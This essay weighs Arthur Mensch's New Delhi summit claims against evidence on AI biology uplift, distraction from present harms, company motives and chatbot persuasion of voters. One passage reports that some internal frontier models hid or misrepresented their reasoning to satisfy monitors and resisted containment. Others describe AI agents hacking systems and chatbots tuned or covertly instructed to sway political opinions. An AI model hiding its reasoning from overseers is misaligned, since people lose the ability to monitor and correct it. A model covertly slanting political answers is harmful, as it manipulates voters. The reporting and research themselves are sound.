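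But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results also showed signs of a modest benefit. 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

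The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. It cannot show how much AI helps a trained biologist, how much the models of December 2026 would help anyone, or whether people can keep control of AI. The researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

The evidence since February has gone against Mensch on control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models had hidden their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought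 researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Anonymous sources can exaggerate, and outsiders cannot inspect unreleased models. Mills also reports that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. But the companies did not deny the problem. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. In September, OpenAI had already canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards.

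Mensch has himself described one serious danger as real. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models, including Mistral's own and Anthropic's Mythos, could find weaknesses in software, suggest ways to exploit them and orchestrate attacks. "Science fiction" is a fair description of human extinction only in the sense that it has not happened. In February it was a doubtful description of AI that helps attackers or escapes from a test, and it is plainly wrong now.

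### Do the warnings draw attention from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how large their impact would be.

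In the first experiment, people who read warnings of extreme risk worried slightly more about present harms, whereas a distraction should have made them worry less. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause extreme harm rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for present harms rose by 0.18. In the third experiment, the rise for extreme harm was about the same size, but the rise for present harms was smaller and could have been chance. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extreme ones, and more likely to do so.

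One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extreme headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of comparisons, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right.

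However, Mensch could reply that the experiments measured worry, while distraction is about scarce time and money. A parliamentary committee that spends its afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't spend the same afternoon on election manipulation, even if its members rate both dangers eight out of ten. The participants also read only a few headlines, and only once, while politicians have heard from AI executives for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim for individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

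AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that the warnings were really aimed at regulators. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with American tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence about smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says AI executives do the opposite, exaggerating future dangers so that present ones look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

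Kayser-Bril cites a sequence of events as evidence. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed AI's risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a pause in training new language models, but none of the executives who signed paused their own work. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

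These events fit a strategy of distraction, but politicians may simply have started talking about more powerful AI because they had just seen ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. Despite the warnings, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, still addresses present harms by regulating AI used in hiring and lending and requiring labels on deepfakes. Kayser-Bril also thinks it unlikely that the executives agreed on a strategy in secret. He thinks they probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, which is less deliberate than what Mensch described.

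Swoboda and colleagues examine the distraction argument more systematically. They identify four ways talk of extreme risk might distract: by attracting hype and investment, letting executives dominate policy debates, shifting corporate messages toward the future, and shifting legislation toward the future. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

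Swoboda and colleagues find most of the distraction argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but ChatGPT explains that rise better than warnings about extinction do. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if warnings of extreme risk drew attention away from present harms. Tobacco and energy executives also gained great influence over policy, usually while playing risks down. They accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased material from training data, for example, may help with discrimination but do nothing to keep an advanced system under control.

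Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. That doesn't make the California example wrong, but readers who discount Altman's warnings because he runs OpenAI have as much reason to be wary of the paper. Its evidence is also mostly American and ends in 2024.

The New Delhi summit itself counts against Mensch's argument, because its declaration, unlike Bletchley's, did not mention AI safety. If warnings of extreme risk were meant to capture governments' attention, they had largely failed by the time he complained about them. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French think tank that works on major AI risks, made nearly the opposite complaint. It titled its newsletter on the summit *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, mocking the declaration's seven "chakras", or themes, for placing no constraints on AI.

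Warnings of extinction may not even be a very good way to distract the public from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Do the people who warn profit from it?

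Companies that warn of extreme risk can profit in several ways. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Strict rules may cost a small competitor proportionally more than a large one, as Mensch complained in June. Companies can also sell protection against the dangers they help to create. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic stood to make money from cyber-defense tools.

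The warnings also don't seem to frighten investors. On 19 November, two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic went public. It raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

But warnings can also cost companies money. Companies face lawsuits over AI that escaped control, and those cases are easier to argue when a chief executive has said the technology is dangerous. Canceling a model wastes the money spent on training it. The industry also helped pay for evidence against one of its own warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, was one of the two funders of the biology trial, though the funders had no authority over its design. A company that wanted only to spread fear would probably not have paid for that trial.

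A motive for saying something does not make it false. Companies that sell smoke detectors profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. A motive does make the statement weaker evidence, because the person might have said it even if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If a chief executive would warn about it 90% of the time when it is real and 80% of the time when it is not, the warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. If a scientist with nothing to sell would warn 90% of the time when it is real but only 20% of the time when it is not, the warning should raise your estimate to about 33%.

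These numbers are invented, but they show the limits of Mensch's argument. If Altman's motives are bad enough, his warning should not change how likely you think the danger is. To show that the danger is less likely, Mensch would need evidence about the danger itself, or at least about what people without a commercial stake believe.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023, largely to speak freely about AI's dangers. He has since appeared with Mensch at a discussion of AI's risks held by the French research institute Ifri (announced in *AI and Systemic Risks*). At the New Delhi summit, Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the current approach to AI safety to Russian roulette (*AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*). Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the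 median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

Some critics of the warnings also have no commercial stake in AI. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, considers it very unlikely that AI will get out of control and destroy humanity, and thinks the idea takes attention from more important problems. Scientists without a commercial stake therefore disagree. Examining motives can show that Mensch was wrong to treat the warnings as something AI companies made up, but it can't settle which scientists are right.

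### What each company was selling in India

Mensch applied his test only to his competitors, but by that test, all four speakers had a reason to say what they said.

| Company | Business in India around the summit | Its leader's message | How the message could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A deal with Tata | Superintelligence may be near, and people everywhere should have access to AI | Buyers want the most powerful product, and wider access means more customers |
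| Google | A $15 billion infrastructure investment | AGI may come within five years and have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution | Makes a very large investment look sensible |
| Anthropic | A deal with Infosys and a new office in Bengaluru | A "country of geniuses" is getting closer, and people may misuse AI | Presents the company as both advanced and careful |
| Mistral | Open models that countries can run themselves | A few companies have too much power, and warnings of extreme risk are a distraction | Gives countries a reason to avoid American suppliers and removes an objection to open models |

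Mistral's interest is at least as direct as the others'. In his speech, Mensch told countries that open-source AI must be the foundation of their digital autonomy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral’s Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty*. But once a company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, and users can train away the safeguards. If AI could help people make biological weapons, governments would have a strong reason to restrict open-weight models in particular. OpenAI could still sell access to a model on its own servers and block dangerous requests, but Mistral's business depends on extreme risks being remote because it would lose much of what makes it different.

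Mistral also uses fear in its marketing. In the foreword to a company white paper, Mensch warns that Europe's dependence on foreign technology could lead to surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms. In July he urged businesses to avoid closed models because their providers could keep customers' data and compete with them. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, observes that this advice steers businesses straight to Mistral. When Mensch accused his competitors of negligence in September, he mentioned that Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring agents. That month the company had raised 3 billion euros to train larger models, in a round led by the chipmaker Samsung, and it had no plans to slow down (Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026)).

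His concern for present harms also has limits. In July 2025 Mistral joined dozens of other European companies in asking the European Union for a two-year pause in the AI Act, whose rules deal largely with the present harms that Mensch says the warnings obscure. He may have thought the rules were badly written, but a critic could say he was putting off regulation of real problems, which is what Mensch accuses Altman and Amodei of doing.

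Warning of extreme risks is also less closely linked to owning influential tools than Mensch suggests. Mistral has had its own assistant, Le Chat, since 2024. Meta has an enormous capacity to influence voters, and its services probably shape what more people read than ChatGPT does, but it has often played extreme risks down. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that existing problems with AI deserved full attention, and was skeptical of futuristic predictions, which is close to what Mensch said in New Delhi.

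None of this shows that Mensch is insincere. He held similar views in 2023, when Mistral was a few months old, and he may have built an open-weight company because he believed them. Amodei may also have co-founded Anthropic because of his beliefs, since he worried about AI safety before he had a company to promote.

### What he and Altman agree on

Mensch and Altman both warned in New Delhi against letting a few organizations control AI. Altman's word "ruin" is arguably stronger than anything Mensch said about control by three or four companies. As a remedy, Altman favors wide access to models that OpenAI still controls, while Mensch wants countries and businesses to have copies they can run and change themselves.

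A dispute later in the year strengthened his case. Nolan (2026) reports in *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that Mistral's offer became more attractive to Europeans after Washington cut off access to a leading American model. Customers who have a copy of a model keep it even if a foreign government cuts off access. But Nolan also reports that Mistral relies on American technology, so its customers would be less independent than Mistral advertises. Nobody could recall their copies, either, if the model turned out to be dangerous.

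Their shared worry also undermines Mensch's distinction between real and fictional risks. Existential risk includes a permanent loss of control that people survive. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden catastrophe caused by AI from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society until it cannot recover. Whether AI can change many votes is a separate question, but if a few companies could control what people think and how they vote, voters might never be able to remove that control, and the influence Mensch fears would itself be an extreme risk.

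## Can AI assistants change how people vote?

Instead of extinction, Mensch pointed to AI's influence on opinions and votes, a danger he thought was already real. AI could influence voters in three main ways. An assistant can argue for a candidate. It can also favor one side in its ordinary answers, without anyone asking it to persuade. And campaigns can use AI to make advertisements and fake videos.

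Mensch mostly meant slanted answers rather than fake videos, because almost anyone can make a fake video, while his "information oligopoly" consists of the few companies that own the popular assistants. On 12 May 2026, he explained the idea under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. He said that AI models have "une certaine politique" (a certain politics) and increasingly stand between people and information, according to the Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). A country without its own models would depend on American and Chinese choices, and on the biases that come with them. The French telecoms regulator, Arcep (2026), had asked in January what would become of the open internet if generative AI became "our main gateway to information".

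### Assistants that argue for a side

In December 2025, two large studies found that a short conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions. Hause Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, tested this with voters' views of candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they asked 2,306 citizens how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of them. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to the Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

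On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. The American effect was probably smaller because nearly every American already had a firm opinion of Trump. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts on whether to legalize psychedelic drugs, a question few people had thought much about. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that roughly a third of the effect remained a month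 later.

The other study, published in *Science*, looked at what makes a chatbot persuasive. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model did. After a month, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

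Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added less than one point. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

Training a model specifically to persuade also helped. The researchers used over 56,000 conversations to build a *reward model*, a second AI system that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the most promising. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

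Most of these methods worked by adding factual claims to the conversation, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the claims became less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, a newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every advantage would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

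The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. David Rand, a senior researcher on both studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Newer models can beat very good human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more. Its advantage was speed, which let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received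 extra coaching. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted 2,782 of these people again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A lasting shift of 1.9 points is impressive for one conversation, but about 85% of the original effect had gone.

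*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) describes two American studies in which neither tailored nor interactive messages clearly beat a generic one. This agrees with the British results about tailoring but not about conversation. The British results on conversation deserve more weight because those experiments were larger.

### How many votes a chatbot could change

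The share of people who changed sides is a more useful measure of changed votes than a shift on a 100-point scale. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale where 100 means certain support for Harris will still vote for Trump. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that about 1 in 25 American participants went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. In Canada and Poland, about 1 in 10 did.

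Suppose 10 million people vote in an election, and one candidate leads 5.05 million to 4.95 million. The trailing campaign has a chatbot that persuades people at the American rate. Each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes.

| Assumption, added to those above it | People who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 5.05 million opponents talk to the chatbot | 202,000 | 404,000 |
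| Only 5% of them are willing to | 10,100 | 20,200 |
| A third of the effect lasts until the vote | 3,400 | 6,700 |
| The rival's chatbot has half as many conversations | 1,700 | 3,400 |

If everyone talked to the chatbot, the trailing candidate would win easily. Under the other assumptions, the chatbot closes only about a thirtieth of the 100,000-vote gap. Even without a rival chatbot, the campaign would need about 3.75 million conversations to close the gap, which is equal to three quarters of the other side's voters. At the Canadian and Polish rate, it would need 1.5 million.

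The 5% is invented, but people's willingness to talk to the chatbots is probably the most important limit. The participants were paid volunteers, and Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be "very hard" to get people to engage with these chatbots outside an experiment. The example also assumes that everyone who switches used to support the rival, but winning over someone who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the margin by one vote rather than two.

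Still, some elections are close enough for a few thousand votes to matter. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Campaigns already text voters, many of whom answer a text more readily than a knock at the door. In the paper on their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of campaigns using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, including a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election.

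### Assistants that lean one way

Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week and sometimes ask about politics, so a popular assistant does not have to find an audience. It could therefore matter more than a source that does, even with a much smaller effect per conversation, if its answers lean the same way and the lean changes opinions.

Most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which argues for a greater variety of assistants. Such measurements depend on what researchers count as neutral. An answer that reports the scientific consensus on climate change may look left-wing in the United States and still be correct.

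Assistants also adapt their answers to users' politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers changed to suit the politics those statements suggested. When it had no information about the user, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

A shared lean could push all users in one direction, while an assistant that agrees with everyone may harden opinions without changing any votes. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a finding that chatbots prone to flattery endorse people's beliefs almost 50% more often than other people do.

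Several experiments suggest that assistants can change opinions without openly arguing for anything. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes one in which people read chatbot summaries of historical events, written in answer to simple questions. Dolan (2026) explains in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that the summaries shifted readers' political opinions even though they were factually accurate. A summary can do this by selection. For example, an accurate account of a strike may give more space to the workers' grievances or to the disruption they caused.

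University of Washington researchers also tested deliberate bias by secretly adding instructions such as "Respond as a radical left U.S. Democrat" to participants' chatbot messages. Participants discussed obscure subjects, including covenant marriage and a wildlife law from 1900, and the biased chatbots significantly influenced their opinions (PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*). The chatbots often did so by reframing the topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025). But the researchers chose these subjects because few people already had strong views on them, and most voters know more about presidential candidates.

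In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed defense spending with chatbots, some of which framed the subject in terms of particular values. The framing changed some people's choices, but participants with strong opinions were more likely to resist it or become surer of their original position.

People are also harder to persuade when they suspect bias. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about economic questions. Researchers first warned some of them that it might be biased, and one version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from the participant's opposing party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. An owner who tilts an assistant's answers therefore risks losing influence if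 users find out.

Myers and Rosenbluth cite Grok as an explicit attempt to make an assistant reflect its owner's views. In June 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok was repeating what the "legacy media" said. The following month xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction. The episode shows how quickly an owner can change an assistant's politics. A slight change in private conversations would be much harder to notice than Grok's posts, which millions of people could see.

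In the example election, suppose half of the 10 million voters use the same assistant, and its slant makes a net 1 in 100 of them switch sides. Those 50,000 people would erase the 100,000-vote lead, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. The rate is only a quarter of what Lin and colleagues found in the United States, and there may be no equally popular assistant leaning the other way to offset the effect. But nobody has measured whether a real assistant's slant changes even 1 vote in 100.

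### AI advertising in the American midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections were the first in which American campaigns used AI advertising on a large scale. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads and that about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, but only because campaigns spent about $50,000 then. Much of the money came late. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, had counted less than half of the final total by early October.

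Some of the ads were crude fakes. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, mentions defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the main targets.

By mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, and most did not disclose it (Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026)). Fortune put that share at over 70%. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that some states require a label, but no federal rule covers AI in political ads.

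There is no good evidence that the ads changed any result. NPR's report after the vote was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). Republicans had paid for most of the ads and lost heavily, and Talarico won. He had made the fakes a campaign issue. In one ad, he walked past television sets that were playing them and told viewers, "No, I'm not a member of the Chinese Communist Party". Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, describes another of his ads, which was labeled "Made by humans, not AI".

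However, an election result cannot prove that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show the ads in randomly chosen places and compare the votes there with votes elsewhere. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point, which is easy to miss in a single race. The midterms are evidence against the idea that AI fakes easily decide elections, but small effects in close races remain possible.

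### Other elections, and France in 2027

The record is similar elsewhere. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide, but a false withdrawal would do far more damage to a candidate in a tight race, especially on the morning of the vote.

The Dutch election the same month is more relevant to Mensch's concern. The national data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting guides and found that, more than half the time, they recommended either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, whatever views the user had entered. The chatbots seem to have favored the best-known party on each side over smaller ones, rather than simply leaning left. The authority did not measure whether anyone followed the advice.

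During Portugal's 2025 elections, people on X publicly asked Grok to settle political arguments, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. An assistant used this way can influence everyone who reads the exchange, including the person who asked.

France elects a president in April 2027. Its government published a national strategy against information manipulation on 11 February 2026, five days before the New Delhi summit began, according to the record of an Assemblée nationale defense committee hearing. France has also set up an AI evaluation institute, Inesia, which has published its first work plan.

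French law bans paid election advertising during the six months before an election, so campaigns there cannot buy ads in that period as campaigns in the American midterms can. Free posts, private messages and AI assistants are bigger concerns. The authorities can ask a platform to remove fake accounts or label a false video, but an assistant that slightly favors one side may never say anything false. The authorities would have to ask it the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers over time to detect the bias.

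### Is influence over votes the main near-term risk?

The evidence supports part of what Mensch said. Chatbots can change political opinions, the best ones do it better than expert humans, and people are bad at noticing when a chatbot's claims are false. The companies that run the most popular assistants could use these abilities without telling anyone.

But "massive influence" on how people vote goes well beyond the evidence. The largest effects were measured in paid participants in conversations designed to persuade, and those effects mostly fade within months. No study covered here shows that AI changed the result of an election. By December 2026 there was better evidence of a danger Mensch had played down, since AI agents had already broken into real computer systems. AI influence on voters is a plausible and serious danger, but he had no good reason to call it *the* real risk of the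 near future.

The evidence could also be missing because the effect is hard to detect. If almost everyone uses the same few assistants for years, researchers have no similar group of non-users for comparison. Studies have mostly tested one or a few conversations, while a regular user may have thousands. The effects might build up, or people might learn to discount what an assistant tells them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research, and answering it would help more in assessing Mensch's claim than another test of a single conversation.

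Governments and companies did little about the problem in New Delhi. Developers signed two commitments there, on usage data and language testing. A week after the summit, *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter ‘AI Unreality’ in Politics* (Gorman and Jagtiani, 2026) called for commitments to address AI fakes in politics.

### Would more suppliers or open models help?

Mensch told the French inquiry that he and his co-founders started Mistral to counter an oligopoly they saw forming, and that publishing models was a way to decentralize AI. Having more suppliers would limit what any one owner could do. In the example election, an assistant with 5 million users could cause 50,000 people to switch their votes. If ten companies shared those users equally and had the same influence over each user, each company could cause only 5,000 people to switch.

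Competition protects voters only if the assistants have different biases. If ten companies train their models on similar text and all the models lean the same way, the total effect is as large as if there were only one. The four chatbots the Dutch authority tested shared a fault even though competing companies had made them. Competition therefore protects voters much better against an owner who deliberately tilts the answers than against a bias nobody chose.

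More choice could also lead people to pick an assistant that agrees with them. Gab, a far-right social network, already has its own chatbot, Arya. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that users trust flattering chatbots more and prefer them, so companies competing for users have a reason to build them. Voters in such a market might hear fewer opposing views than they do now, even though it would have no oligopoly.

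Open-weight models have a further advantage: the original developer cannot secretly change a copy that someone else runs, so researchers can test that copy for as long as they like. In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had access to the best models, the companies supplying them could still decide which positions the models would argue for. Open models weaken that power, which is a good argument for Mensch's remedy.

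Open-weight models also make deliberate persuasion easier for everyone else. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made a small open-weight Llama model as persuasive as GPT-4o, and many models of that size can run on a laptop. A foreign government or an extremist group could remove any safeguards from such a model and train it to persuade. Open weights would give more people the power to influence voters, but some of them would be less accountable than OpenAI or Google.

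Mistral does little to break up the oligopoly in the consumer market. Mensch told the inquiry that the company's consumer business was not significant, and its customers are mostly companies and public institutions. A French ministry that runs a Mistral model gains independence from American suppliers, but this changes nothing for a voter who asks ChatGPT about the candidates.

Vargiu and Nai propose requiring companies to disclose what they train their models to do and when people are talking to an AI. Outside researchers could also ask every major assistant the same political questions each week and publish any changes in the answers. These tests would make secret changes riskier for owners, though they would not make a biased assistant fair. They would work on both closed and open models.
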